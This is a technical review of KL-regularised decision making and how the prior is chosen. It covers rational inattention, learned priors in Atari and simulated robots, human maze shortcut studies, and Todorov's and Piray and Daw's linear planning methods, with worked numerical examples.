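Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm in the penalty from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing a set of possibilities to a target subset. The cost depends only on the target's probability p under the current distribution, a less probable target costs more, and narrowing in two stages costs the same in total as narrowing in one. Only a positive multiple of −log p satisfies all three. If the multiple is β, a target with probability 1/100 costs 4.6β, whether it is reached in one step or in two steps of probability 1/10 that cost 2.3β each.

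The rejection sampler from the three-action example shows what this search could look like. If r_max is the highest reward available, the sampler accepts a drawn action with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). Averaging this over the prior gives the chance that a try succeeds, and the expected number of draws is one divided by that chance:

N = exp(r_max/β) / Z

Taking logs, and using the fact that the soft value is β log Z, gives

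β log N = r_max − soft value = ( r_max − expected reward ) + β KL(π*||π0)

With the skewed prior and β = 1, the sampler needs about six draws and the left side is 1.80. Of this, 1.68 is reward the agent gives up by not always taking C, and 0.12 is the KL penalty. The KL divergence alone therefore greatly understates how long this sampler searches. Ortega and colleagues obtain the same two terms by defining an action's reward as the negative of the cost of finding it, up to a constant. Maximising the regularised objective then minimises the total cost of the search.

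The number of draws does not depend on how many options there are. Ortega and colleagues simulated a million options with a uniform prior and rewards that follow the curve x² between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, the formula gives an average of about 19 draws, with an average reward of 0.89, compared with 0.33 for a random pick. Splitting an option into finer sub-options also leaves the number of draws unchanged, provided the sub-options divide the original option's prior probability among them and together have the same soft value.

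The sampler needs to know r_max or an upper bound on it. If the agent in the three-action example believes the best reward is 4 rather than 3, it still samples correctly but needs about 16 draws instead of 6. If it believes the best reward is 2, it accepts B and C whenever it draws them, so the probability of C falls from 6% to 2%.

Nats are also a poor measure of time. Under the skewed prior, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 multiplies the expected number of draws by 14, but the log of that number rises only from 1.8 to 4.4. A searcher who pays for every draw therefore faces a steeper cost than the log implies. In Ortega and Braun's example, a searcher who draws numbers between 1 and 10, keeps the largest and pays 0.02 per draw does best to stop after about 35 draws.

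An agent that worked out the best trade-off between reward and thinking would face a harder problem than one that just looked for the best action, and it would have to include the extra thinking in the trade-off too. Ortega and Braun avoid this regress by assuming that the agent does not reason about its constraints. It searches until its resources run out, and an observer can then describe its choices as if it had maximised the regularised objective. On this account, the prior is whatever policy the agent starts with. Ortega and Lee (2018) make the same assumption in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*.

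### The best prior for a set of problems

Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, ask which prior would serve an agent best if it had to face many situations with the same one. Suppose situation s occurs with probability p(s), and the agent follows the policy π(a|s) there. Let m(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s) be the average of these policies. For any prior μ,

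Σ p(s) KL( π(·|s) || μ ) = Σ p(s) KL( π(·|s) || m ) + KL( m || μ )

This follows from splitting log(π/μ) into log(π/m) + log(m/μ). The second part does not depend on s, so averaging it over situations and actions gives Σ m(a) log(m(a)/μ(a)), which is KL(m||μ). That term is never negative and is zero only when μ = m, so the prior with the lowest average penalty is m, the average of the policies.

With this prior, the average penalty equals β times the mutual information between situation and action, which measures how much an observer could learn about the situation by seeing the action. An agent that does the same thing everywhere has zero mutual information and so no penalty. With any other prior, the average penalty is larger than β times the mutual information. *Decision, Inference, and Information* describes the same relationship for habits. The divergence from an agent's habits is an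 upper bound on the information rate, and the bound becomes tight once the agent has learned its habits from its own behaviour.

The policies depend on the prior too, so the agent has to find both together. Genewein and Braun use a Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with any prior that gives every action some probability, computes the optimal policy in each situation, replaces the prior with the average of those policies, and repeats. For single-step problems, this converges to the optimum. *A space of goals* (2021) applies a similar scheme to problems with many steps, starting from a uniform policy.

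The best prior can change abruptly with β. In one of Genewein and Braun's examples, an agent faces two equally likely tasks. One action gives a reward of 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, another gives 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and a third gives 0.7 in both. When β is small, the best prior is split evenly between the two specialised actions and gives the third no probability. Once β passes about 0.55, the prior puts all its probability on the third action, so the agent always takes it. Just below that point, the agent picks the right specialised action about 86% of the time, so its expected reward drops from 0.86 to 0.70 at the switch. The information penalty also falls to zero there, which exactly offsets the lost reward.

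### Paying to learn what the actions are worth

Matějka and McKay arrive at the same mathematics from economics, through an approach called rational inattention. Their decision maker has beliefs about the state of the world, which determines the payoff of each action, but doesn't know the state and can buy information before choosing. The decision maker is free to choose what to learn about and how much. A firm hiring staff, for example, decides what to ask the candidates and how long to interview them. The cost is β times the mutual information between the state and the signal the decision maker receives. Matějka and McKay motivate this cost as a price per yes-or-no question, and say that their results depend crucially on it.

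Their argument starts by removing the signals. If two different signals lead to the same action, the decision maker has paid to tell them apart and then ignored the difference. At the optimum each action therefore goes with a single signal, and the information bought equals the mutual information between state and action. The problem becomes one of choosing π(a|s) to maximise expected payoff minus β times that mutual information. Theorem 1 gives the solution:

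π(a|s) = π0(a) exp( r(a,s)/β ) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ π0(b) exp( r(b,s)/β )

This is the optimal policy of a KL-regularised agent whose prior policy is π0(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s), the overall probability of taking action a before learning anything about the state. This prior policy is a distribution over actions determined by the solution, unlike the prior belief p(s), which is a distribution over states that the decision maker starts with.

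Substituting the formula back into the objective removes the policy and leaves a problem in the prior alone. The decision maker chooses π0 to maximise the average soft value,

Σ p(s) β log Z(s)

Differentiating with respect to π0(a), subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives what Matějka and McKay call the normalisation condition. Every action with positive prior probability must satisfy

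Σ p(s) exp( r(a,s)/β ) / Z(s) = 1

Multiplying both sides by π0(a) shows again that the prior is the average policy. For an action with zero prior probability, the left side can be at most 1, since otherwise the decision maker would gain by moving a little probability to it. Actions with zero prior probability are common. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) shows that rationally inattentive people consider only some of the available options, and that which ones they consider depends on beliefs as well as payoffs.

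In this model, the optimal prior is uniform and choices follow the standard logit formula, consistent with Luce's rule, if the payoffs can differ and the actions are indistinguishable in advance, meaning that no reshuffling of their names would change the decision maker's beliefs. No other condition on the beliefs is needed.

Compared with Ortega and Braun's agent, this decision maker does a lot without penalty. They choose the best of all possible ways of learning, but the penalty covers only the information they acquire, not the work of deciding which information to acquire. The regress that Ortega and Braun wanted to avoid therefore remains, and economists usually deal with it by treating the model as a description of behaviour.

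### A two-state example

Suppose there are two states and two actions. The action that matches the state pays 1, the other pays 0, and β = 1. Let p be the probability of state 1 and q the prior probability of action 1. The normalisation conditions for the two actions are a pair of equations with the solution

q = ( p(1 + e) − 1 ) / ( e − 1 )

where e is about 2.718, as long as this lies between 0 and 1.

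| Probability of state 1 | Optimal prior on action 1 | Right action in state 1 | Right action in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 87% | 52% |
| 0.70 | 0.93 | 97% | 16% |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

The optimal prior is more lopsided than the decision maker's belief. A decision maker who thinks state 1 has a probability of 0.6 takes action 1 about 72% of the time, and in state 2 chooses correctly only slightly more than half the time. Above a probability of e/(1 + e), or about 0.73, they stop gathering information and always take action 1. At p = 0.75 they are therefore wrong a quarter of the time, but checking would bring no net gain. Lowering the cost of information, β, raises the cut-off, which is 0.88 at β = 0.5.

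In this example, with p = 0.6, the decision maker takes the right action 73% of the time under either a uniform prior or the optimal prior. Choosing the optimal prior raises the net score from 0.620 to 0.640 entirely by reducing the penalty from 0.111 to 0.091.

People may do something similar. *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* reports an experiment in which some stimuli occurred more often than others, so the optimal prior was not uniform. All participants performed close to the best attainable trade-off between information and reward. This is fairly weak evidence that they had tuned their priors, because acting on the optimal prior alone was only slightly better than chance, and their expected performance would have been much the same with a uniform prior.

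### Duplicates, similar buses and a new option

Debreu's objection does not apply to this decision maker. If two actions have the same payoff in every state, their exponential terms are also equal, so the average soft value depends only on the sum of their prior probabilities. Adding a second bus that is known to be identical to the first therefore leaves the train's probability unchanged, and the two buses can split their share in any way.

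Matějka and McKay extend this to buses that are similar but not identical. A traveller chooses between a red bus, a blue bus and a train that is worth 1/2 for certain. Each bus is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0), and the two speeds have correlation ρ. When ρ = 1, the buses are duplicates, and the traveller takes one of them with total probability 1/2. When ρ = −1, one bus is always fast, so the traveller ignores the train and learns only which bus to take.

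The cases in between depend on how heavily information is penalised. At ρ = 0, a traveller who could learn the speeds without penalty would take the train 25% of the time, whenever both buses were slow. At β = 0.4, solving the normalisation conditions shows that the traveller takes the train only about 15% of the time, because they devote more of their attention to choosing between the buses. Once ρ falls below about −0.31, the train's prior probability is zero, even though at that threshold there is still a 17% chance that both buses are slow and the train is the best choice.

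Adding an option can even make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Random utility models, in which people pick the option with the highest noisy payoff, rule this out. Suppose state 1 has probability 0.75 and β = 0.5. A safe option pays 1/2 in both states, and a gamble pays 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Matějka and McKay solve problems of this form in their *Supplementary material* (2014), and with these numbers the decision maker takes the safe option without learning anything about the state. Now add a third option that pays 2 in state 1 and −2 in state 2. The payoffs now differ enough between states to make finding out the state worthwhile, and a decision maker who finds that it is state 2 will want the gamble. The safe option is no longer chosen, and the gamble's overall probability rises from zero to about 25%. In state 2, the decision maker takes the gamble 99% of the time.

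A fixed list of prior probabilities, with entries deleted and the rest rescaled as the menu changes, could not produce these results. For a given set of beliefs, the choice probabilities still obey a version of Luce's axiom, in which changing one action's payoff does not affect the odds between two others. When the menu or the beliefs change, the decision maker chooses a new prior, which can change those odds.

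### Learning the prior in Atari games

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019), in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*, built a learning algorithm on this idea. Soft Q-learning estimates the long-run values Q(s,a) from experience, normally with a uniform prior. Their version, MIRL, also learns a prior over actions. After each step, it moves the prior a small distance towards the current policy in the state it has just visited:

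new π0(a) = (1 − α) π0(a) + α π(a|s)

where α is a small learning rate. If the policy stays fixed, the prior converges to the policy's average over the states the agent visits. The same prior applies in every state, so it records which joystick moves are useful in the game as a whole. When the agent explores at random, it draws from this prior instead of choosing all moves equally often. The penalty is strong early in training, when the value estimates are poor, and weakens as they improve, which limits how much the prior restricts the final policy.

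In a corridor with the goal at the right-hand end, MIRL learned to go right faster than ordinary Q-learning or soft Q-learning with a uniform prior. In a square grid where the agent had to go left exactly once, MIRL did about as well as the other two.

In their main test, Grau-Moya and colleagues compared MIRL with soft Q-learning and an unregularised deep Q-network (DQN) on 19 Atari games, with 50 million steps of play per game. They scaled the scores so that random play gets 0% and a human player 100%. At the end of training, MIRL's median score was about 30% higher than soft Q-learning's and 50% higher than DQN's. It reached soft Q-learning's final level in about half the steps, and DQN's in about a fifth. The best snapshot from each run averaged 413% for MIRL, 389% for soft Q-learning and 356% for DQN. MIRL had the highest score in 11 games, soft Q-learning in five and DQN in three.

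The results varied a lot between games. In Up N Down, MIRL scored 394% against 231% for soft Q-learning, but in Alien it scored 40% against 102% for DQN. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the best-snapshot measure "not very robust". In a further comparison on eight games, they gave soft Q-learning the same exploration method as MIRL, drawing random moves from a learned prior, but kept the uniform prior in its value estimates. This helped slightly but did not close the gap, so most of MIRL's advantage on those games came from using the learned prior in the value estimates. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) later extended the approach to actor-critic methods, the family that includes SAC.

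### Whether this settles the choice of prior

Rational inattention determines the best prior only for a given distribution of problems. In the two-state example, the prior of 0.72 is optimal if state 1 has a probability of 0.6. If a designer fixes that prior but the true probability is 0.4, the agent's average score is 0.559, compared with 0.620 for a uniform prior. This loss is about three times what the tuned prior would have gained over the uniform one had the designer been right. The tuned prior beats the uniform one only if state 1 occurs more than 55% of the time.

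A designer who doesn't know the distribution could treat every state as equally likely, but would still have to decide which states to list separately, the same problem that arose for actions in the two-bus example. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, make a related point about the principle of maximum entropy, which people often use to choose a distribution without favouring any outcome. Its standard derivation starts with items dropped into equally probable buckets, so it already assumes a uniform reference distribution.

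In a problem with many steps, the agent's behaviour affects which states it visits. An agent that rarely goes left rarely reaches the states where going left earns a high reward. Its average policy, which serves as the prior, therefore gives left a low probability, and this makes the agent go left even less. In a single-step problem, the states don't depend on what the agent does, and the alternating updates converge to the best prior from any starting prior with full support. Grau-Moya and colleagues leave the convergence of their scheme to future work.

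The updates also can't restore an action once its prior probability is zero, because each round multiplies π0(a) by the left side of the normalisation condition. In the two-state example with p = 0.75, this factor settles at about 0.96 for action 2, so the action's probability shrinks by 4% to 5% a round but never reaches zero. If it starts at one half, it is below 10⁻²⁰ after 1,000 rounds. If the probability of state 2 then rises to 0.75, the factor rises to about 2.1 and action 2 overtakes action 1 in fewer than 70 rounds, unless a computer has already rounded action 2's probability to zero.

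That recovery assumes that the agent can compute the payoff of action 2 without trying it. An agent that learns only from its own experience would almost never sample an action with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so it would not find out that the action had become useful. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in MIRL, which may give a very low probability to an action that is useful only once and heavily penalised the rest of the time, and so never explore it. They suggest mixing some uniform random choice into the exploration. Every action would then be tried sometimes, but how often would again depend on how the designer lists the actions.

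## People finding shortcuts: a learned route as prior

Someone who has walked the same route many times is inclined to take the familiar turning at each junction. In Ortega and Braun's account, the prior is whatever a person does before deliberating, so the familiar route is an obvious candidate for it. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* (Lancia, Eluchans and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to people in a virtual maze. It set the prior to the route participants learned in training and treated departures from that route as a mental cost.

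### The maze experiment

The data came from an earlier experiment by Boone, Maghen and Hegarty, *Instructions matter* (2019). The maze had six intersections and 12 landmarks, such as a bicycle and a red stepladder. In training, arrows led each participant five times along the same route, which ran around the edge of the maze and passed every landmark. In each of 40 test trials, the participant started at one landmark and had to reach another. One group could take any route, while the other had to take a shortcut. The trained route always reached the goal eventually, so nobody in the first group had to leave it.

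Lancia and colleagues don't state how many people they analysed, but the degrees of freedom in their tests suggest roughly 80 to 90. *Understanding Differences in Wayfinding Strategies* (Hegarty, He and colleagues, 2021) reports 71 students who started with the free instruction across the original experiments.

To apply the model, Lancia and colleagues represented the maze as 66 connected nodes with up to four moves at each. The prior picks the trained move on the trained route and is uniform everywhere else. They estimated a participant's policy from the moves made at each node during a single trial, then summed the policy's KL divergence from the prior across the visited nodes. Reward was minus the number of steps.

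Taken literally, a prior that always picks the trained move makes the KL divergence infinite for any departure from the route. The reported values are finite, so the calculation must give other moves some small probability, but the description of the method omits it. The size of that probability matters because leaving the route once adds 4.6 nats if it is 0.01 and 9.2 nats if it is 0.0001.

Estimating a policy from one trial also makes careless choices look effortful. A person who turns at random at a two-way junction has zero divergence from a uniform prior there. But they take only one turning in any one trial, so the estimated policy takes that turning with probability 1, and its divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

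Under the model, if the prior makes a shortcut 100 times less likely than the trained route, the shortcut becomes the more likely choice once it saves more than 4.6β steps. People who are free to choose should therefore take a shortcut more often when it saves more steps.

In the free group, divergence per step rose with the number of steps the shortest route would save (slope 0.06, p = 0.01). In the group told to take shortcuts, it hardly changed (slope 0.01, p = 0.49), which makes sense because the instruction had largely made the choice for them. Lancia and colleagues fitted the two lines separately and don't report a test of whether the slopes differ. The free group's result fits a penalty on divergence better than a fixed budget, since an agent with a budget would use all of it even for a small gain.

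The evidence that the model fits people's behaviour is weaker. For each start and goal, Lancia and colleagues calculated the shortest average route attainable at each level of divergence. About a third of participants in the free group came very close to this limit, compared with about a quarter of those told to take shortcuts. The shortcut group took shorter routes but diverged more per step, and their routes were more often longer than that divergence required. Most people's divergence also varied a lot between trials, though it should vary somewhat under the model because shortcuts save more on some trials than on others.

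The study didn't compare the learned prior with a uniform prior or any other model of route choice, so it can't show that the trained route is the better prior. Its only comparison was between predictors of hesitation. People stopped and looked around more at nodes where the right move depended heavily on the goal (a correlation of 0.61), but a standard measure of how many shortest paths pass through a node predicted hesitation just as well (0.64).

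### Turning planning into linear equations

Todorov showed in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* that, for a large class of problems, planning with a KL penalty is easier than finding the shortest route, even though the agent has to weigh its prior as well as the distance at every junction.

In Todorov's set-up, the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. Let p(s′|s) be the default dynamics, meaning the probabilities of moving from s to s′ if the agent does nothing to change them, and let u(s′|s) be the probabilities it chooses. In state s it receives r(s) and pays β KL(u||p). Without discounting, the recursion for the soft value becomes

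v(s) = r(s) + β log Σ p(s′|s) exp( v(s′)/β )

Now divide by β, exponentiate both sides, and write z(s) for exp(v(s)/β). This gives

z(s) = exp( r(s)/β ) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′)

Without the logarithm, the equations are linear, with one unknown, z(s), for each state. After solving them, the agent moves from s to s′ with probability proportional to p(s′|s) z(s′).

Exponentiating makes the recursion linear here because the agent's choice determines the next state. In the general multi-step recursion, an average over chance events sits outside the logarithm, and exponentiating doesn't remove it. Discounting also breaks the linearity, because it raises z(s′) to the power of the discount factor.

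Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, used the equation to find shortest paths on a map of 190,914 internet routers. With β = 1 and a large cost per step, the KL penalty is small compared with the cost of travel, so dividing an agent's total cost by the cost per step gives approximately the length of the shortest path. At a cost of 40 per step, rounding down gave every length exactly, and the method was about five times faster than dynamic programming. If the step cost is too large, some values of z become so small that a computer stores them as zero.

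### Two doors and two priors

A four-state example is small enough to solve by hand. A corridor joins two places, A and B. Door X is next to A and door Y is next to B, and both doors lead to the goal, which is worth 0. From A, a person can go to B or through X. From B, they can go back to A or through Y. Each step from A or B gives a reward of −1, and β = 1. For someone starting at A, going through X takes one step and going through Y takes two.

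With a uniform prior, the equations are

e z(A) = 0.5 z(B) + 0.5

e z(B) = 0.5 z(A) + 0.5

By symmetry, z(A) and z(B) both equal 0.5/(e − 0.5), or about 0.225. From A, the person takes door X with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.225), or about 82%.

Now suppose that training always led from A through B to Y, and that the prior gives each trained move a probability of 0.9. The equations become

e z(A) = 0.9 z(B) + 0.1

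e z(B) = 0.1 z(A) + 0.9

Substituting the second into the first gives z(A) = (0.1e + 0.81)/(e² − 0.09), or about 0.148, so z(B) is about 0.337. The probability of taking door X from A is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.337), or 25%. The trained person knows the maze perfectly and would save a step by using X, but usually takes the longer route. At β = 0.25, the same person would take X 87% of the time.

### A stored map of where the prior leads

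Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, proposed that the brain plans in roughly this way. Their main interest was in what happens when goals change. To see how the method copes, leave the values of the two doors open and solve the trained person's equations again:

z(A) = 0.037 exp(r(X)) + 0.111 exp(r(Y))

z(B) = 0.0014 exp(r(X)) + 0.335 exp(r(Y))

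The four coefficients depend on the layout, the step cost, β and the prior, but not on what is behind the doors. A person who has stored them can plan for any new values of X and Y with a few multiplications. For a larger maze, the general form is

z = M P exp(r/β), with M = (D − T)⁻¹

Here z lists the unknowns for the non-goal states and r lists the values of the goals. T holds the prior's probabilities of moving between non-goal states, P holds its probabilities of stepping from those states to each goal, and D is a diagonal matrix with exp(−reward/β) for each non-goal state. Piray and Daw call M the default representation. Each entry of MP is a sum over all paths from a state to a goal, with each path weighted by its prior probability and discounted exponentially for the negative rewards along it.

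Suppose the person now learns that door Y gives an electric shock, with a reward of −5. The stored coefficients stay the same, and only exp(r(Y)) changes, from 1 to 0.0067.

| Prior | Takes X from A, both doors worth 0 | Takes X from A, Y worth −5 | Turns back from B, Y worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 82% | 96% | 97% |
| Trained on the route through Y | 25% | 97% | 39% |

From A, the trained person replans at once and almost never sets off along the old route, although the prior still favours it by nine to one. From B, they walk into the shock 61% of the time. Turning back and leaving through X would earn 4 more units of reward, but it requires two moves that each have a probability of 0.1 under the prior, while walking into the shock requires one move with a probability of 0.9. Turning back would need an advantage of ln 90, or about 4.5 units, to overcome those odds.

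Rats can replan in this way too. In a 1949 experiment, rats explored a maze with two end-boxes and then received a shock in one of them. On their next run they avoided the path to that box, although they had not walked it since the shock. In Piray and Daw's simulation of the experiment, the agent did the same.

An older theory, the successor representation, also stores a map, but one that records how often the agent expects to visit each state under its current policy. It can explain the shocked end-box result, but it fails when a new reward would also change the agent's later choices. In one experiment, people learned a three-stage task and then discovered that an end point they used to avoid had become very valuable. Many changed their first choice, though they had never made the whole trip to the new reward. A successor map learned under the old policy predicts no visits to that end point,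 so it gives the agent no reason to change its first choice. The default representation still includes the path, provided that the prior gives it some probability.

Moving a wall is harder, because it changes M. Piray and Daw show that the agent can add a correction to the old M instead of calculating a new one, and the computation this takes grows with the number of states whose exits have changed. In their other simulations, agents with a uniform prior found the shortest path between every pair of states in a 10 × 10 maze, and came close to the lowest possible cost in a decision tree with seven levels.

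The method is less reliable when actions have uncertain results. It first solves the problem as if the agent could choose the next state, then looks for the actions that come closest to producing the chosen probabilities. In one of Piray and Daw's examples, both actions in one state lead to +10 or −10 with equal chance. The agent plans as if it could pick +10, so it heads for that state when it should avoid it. This is the same optimism Levine warned about. Piray and Daw predict that people will either make more errors on such problems or spend longer planning, and said in 2021 that they knew of no test of this prediction.

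### Habits and cognitive control

So far the prior has stayed fixed while goals changed. To model habits, Piray and Daw instead raised the prior probability of a move from one state to another slightly each time the agent made it. They trained an agent for 1,000 episodes to find a goal in one of four rooms. The trained agent then did better than one with a uniform prior when the goal moved within the same room, but worse when the goal moved to a different room, because it kept going into the old room first.

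Piray and Daw treat cognitive control, the ability to override an automatic response, as a departure from the prior. In the Stroop task, people see the name of a colour printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink. They make more errors than when they read the word, which is the more practised response. Piray and Daw give ink naming a prior probability of 0.2. With no reward at stake, the optimal policy names the ink 20% of the time, and with a reward of 2 and β = 1 it does so 65% of the time. An earlier study of 20 people found that paying for correct answers reduced Stroop errors, and the simulation reproduces the direction of that effect.

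They also simulate an odder bias called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. A rat learns that a light goes with a certain food, and separately that pressing a lever produces that food. When the light later comes on, the rat favours that lever, although the light doesn't change what the lever does. In the simulation, the light raises the prior probability of the matching food from one third to one half. Since all the foods are worth the same, the rule for ties applies, and the optimal policy keeps the prior's odds whether each food is worth 5 or nothing. This fits published data from 16 rats, whose bias persisted after they had eaten their fill.

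Piray and Daw ran simulations and compared some of them with published results, but collected no new experimental data. They used a uniform prior for replanning, a learned one for the four rooms, and one set by hand for the Stroop task and the rats. As they acknowledge, the biases depend only on the KL penalty, so an agent that learned by trial and error and stored no map would show them too.

Evidence for the map itself has to come from replanning and from the brain. Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. In one experiment, walls that forced rats to run a zigzag course changed the cells' firing pattern, but training rats to run the same course in an open space did not. Piray and Daw take this as a sign that the brain's map reflects a stable prior rather than the animal's current behaviour. This seems to conflict with their account of habits, in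 which the prior follows behaviour. They reconcile the two by having the prior change slowly, but we can't tell from the data how slowly.

### Whether the prior explains too much

This freedom to choose the prior is the main problem for the theory. Because prior and reward are exchangeable at a fixed β, a prior fitted to people's choices can absorb anything the reward model leaves out. If people avoid shortcuts because they are afraid of getting lost, a modeller who counts only steps will infer a strong prior for the familiar route. The same problem arises when researchers infer reward from behaviour. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* does this with Todorov's objective, so the inferred rewards depend on the assumed default dynamics.

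Lancia and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fixing the prior before the test begins. They give every participant the same prior, taken from the training route. Unlike a fitted prior, it does not depend on the choices participants make in the test. But they do not measure what each person would do without deliberating.

The difference matters when people walk the trained route backwards. The assigned prior gives a low probability to the backward step at every node, so the model penalises this behaviour heavily, which Lancia and colleagues concede is not necessarily plausible. *Variation in Human Navigation Strategies* classified by strategy the routes that 368 people took in a maze of the same kind. People who were free to choose followed the trained route on 27% of trials and its reverse on 11%. Those told to take a shortcut followed the trained route on 17% of trials and its reverse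 on 10%. Walking the route backwards therefore looks more like a second habit than a heavily penalised departure from habit. A modeller could add this second habit to the prior, but doing so after seeing the data would bring back the original objection.

Experiments in other mazes suggest different priors. In *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies during spatial learning*, people in a virtual copy of a classic rat maze either followed the route they had learned or headed for a light, even when a shortcut was available. Going towards a visible light may take as little thought as following a familiar path.

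Fixing the prior also doesn't help if the rest of the model is wrong. The model assumes that people know the maze, and many may not. In *Tracing a Route and Finding a Shortcut*, only 50 of 116 people found one of the two shortest paths when asked to find a shortcut after learning a route. Someone who doesn't know where a shortcut leads may stay on the route however little mental effort it takes to leave it. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Boone, Maghen and Hegarty found that people took more shortcuts when told to, and that extra practice didn't account for the increase, so some of those who normally kept to the route were able to leave it.

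Hegarty and colleagues describe one experiment in which the threat of a shock made people more likely to follow learned routes, and another in which time pressure did. A higher β would produce this result, but so would difficulty recalling the layout under stress. In *Importance of Path Planning Variability*, Krichmar and He used path-planning algorithms from robotics to simulate agents, and made them switch between learned routes and shortcuts by changing the relative cost of the learned route. Sensitivity to cost is therefore not specific to models with a KL penalty.

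A stronger test would train two groups on different routes through the same maze and then give them the same goals. Subtracting one group's log-odds of choosing one complete route over another from the other group's would cancel the reward term, even if the experimenter had the rewards wrong, and leave only the difference between the priors. None of the experiments above does this. It would work only if both groups had the same β and knew the maze equally well, which is hard to arrange because training on a route makes it habitual but also teaches people where it goes.

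## Simulated robots: what a learned prior sees and how certain it is

The designer of a simulated robot can choose what the prior observes and read off the probability it assigns to any movement, whereas researchers in the maze studies could not control what people learned from their training. Galashov et al. and Tirumala et al., largely the same team at DeepMind, trained a prior alongside the agent but withheld some of the agent's observations, usually the goal, from the prior.

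### Hiding the goal from the prior

The robots were simulated bodies such as a four-legged walker with eight motors and a humanoid with 21. The agent observes its own joint positions and speeds as well as the location of its target. In the simplest version, the prior receives only the joint readings. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts, with a new goal drawn at random for each episode.
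2. Training adjusts the prior to predict the agent's actions from the joint readings, by minimising the divergence of the agent's policy from the prior.
3. Training adjusts the agent to maximise reward minus β times its divergence from the updated prior.

In the second step, the prior receives the same input in many situations with different goals. The best prior averages the agent's behaviour over these situations, as the earlier result about shared priors implies, so it encodes how to walk but not where to go. Suppose that at some point in its stride the robot has to push with its left hind leg wherever it is going. The prior can predict this exactly, so the agent incurs no penalty for doing it. If the robot then has to turn in one of four equally likely directions, the prior gives each a probability of 1/4, and the agent incurs a penalty of β ln 4, or about 1.4β.

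In both studies, the divergence was low while the robot walked towards a target and spiked when it had to turn towards the next one. When Tirumala and colleagues let the prior alone control the humanoid, it walked forward with occasional sharp turns.

The earlier link between the average penalty and mutual information also holds here, with the hidden observations in place of the situation. The objective therefore favours goal-dependent behaviour only when it earns enough reward.

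The approach helps most when reward is rare. A quadruped that moves its joints at random will hardly ever reach a target. Once it has learned to reach nearby targets, the prior makes walking its default, and it can reach distant ones too. Galashov and colleagues found that a prior with limited information considerably sped up learning for the quadruped and the humanoid when they were rewarded only for reaching a goal. It had little or no effect when reward came at every step, or when the body was a simple jumping ball. They suggest that frequent reward already gives the agent enough guidance, and that a simple body has few movement patterns for the prior to learn.

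### Seeing everything or nothing

A prior that receives all of the agent's observations can copy the agent's policy exactly. The penalty is then zero whatever the agent does, and the objective reduces to reward alone. In practice the copy lags behind the agent, so the penalty slows changes in the policy. Galashov and colleagues tested something close to this by penalising divergence from a recent copy of the agent's own policy, refreshed every 100 steps. When the quadruped had to reach a moving target, this worked better than an entropy bonus but not as well as a prior restricted to joint readings.

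A prior that receives no observations gives the same action probabilities in every situation, like the one MIRL learned in Atari games. Galashov and colleagues tried such a prior on DMLab-30, a set of 30 first-person tasks such as finding a way through a maze. Combining all the basic movements gives 648 actions. Researchers usually cut these down to nine by hand, and more of the nine move forward than backward. A uniform prior over the nine already favours moving forward, just as duplicates favoured "Right" in the four-room maze.

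With all 648 actions, the agent with a uniform prior did worse than agents with any of three learned priors. Even the learned prior that ignored the situation did surprisingly well. It gave about 70% of its probability to actions that move forward and 10% to those that move backward. When Galashov and colleagues returned to the nine hand-picked actions, the learned priors gave no improvement, which suggests that the people who picked those actions had already supplied most of what the prior could learn.

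Between these extremes, the right amount of information depends on the task. Tirumala and colleagues had a four-legged "ant" push a box to one target and then walk to another, with a reward of 10 for each part and 50 more for completing both. Many agents learned to walk to the target but never discovered that moving the box was rewarded. The agent learned fastest when its prior received the joint readings and the box's position. That prior pushed the box around when run by itself. A prior with only joint readings wandered, and one with joint readings and the targets' positions walked from target to target. Each prior would suit a different task. If touching the box were penalised, for example, the prior that helped most here would probably be the worst of the three.

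### Reusing a prior on a new task

A prior without access to the goal should still be useful when the goal changes. Galashov and colleagues trained priors on simpler tasks, froze them, and used them to train a quadruped on a similar push-then-walk task. All the priors sped up learning. The one trained on a walking task helped least, one trained on a box-moving task helped more, and one trained on the same box-moving task with the box's position as an additional input helped most.

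In another transfer experiment by Tirumala and colleagues, a point that could move in two dimensions had to visit targets in sequence. Which target came next depended on the previous two, and some were much more likely than others. The agent's policy received the next target as input, but the prior did not. In the new task, the agent had to discover a particular sequence of four targets, with a reward of 10 for each correct visit and 50 more for finishing.

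Before any training on the new task, a prior with a memory of earlier steps scored 82.0 on average when it controlled the point by itself. A prior without memory scored 33.9, even though it received an extra signal showing how far through the sequence it was. It had learned to visit targets more or less uniformly at random, while the prior with memory had learned which target usually came next. Agents trained with either prior learned the new task much faster, and those with the memory prior learned fastest. But the prior also supplied the agent's starting weights in this experiment, so we can't attribute the speed-up to the penalty alone. Tirumala and colleagues had also chosen a sequence that was likely under the training pattern, and the same knowledge could have slowed the agent down on an unlikely one.

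Transfer failed in one case. On a task where the agent had to bring two boxes together, one type of prior slowed learning. Some priors of this type had performed poorly even on the task they were trained on, and leaving them out improved the result.

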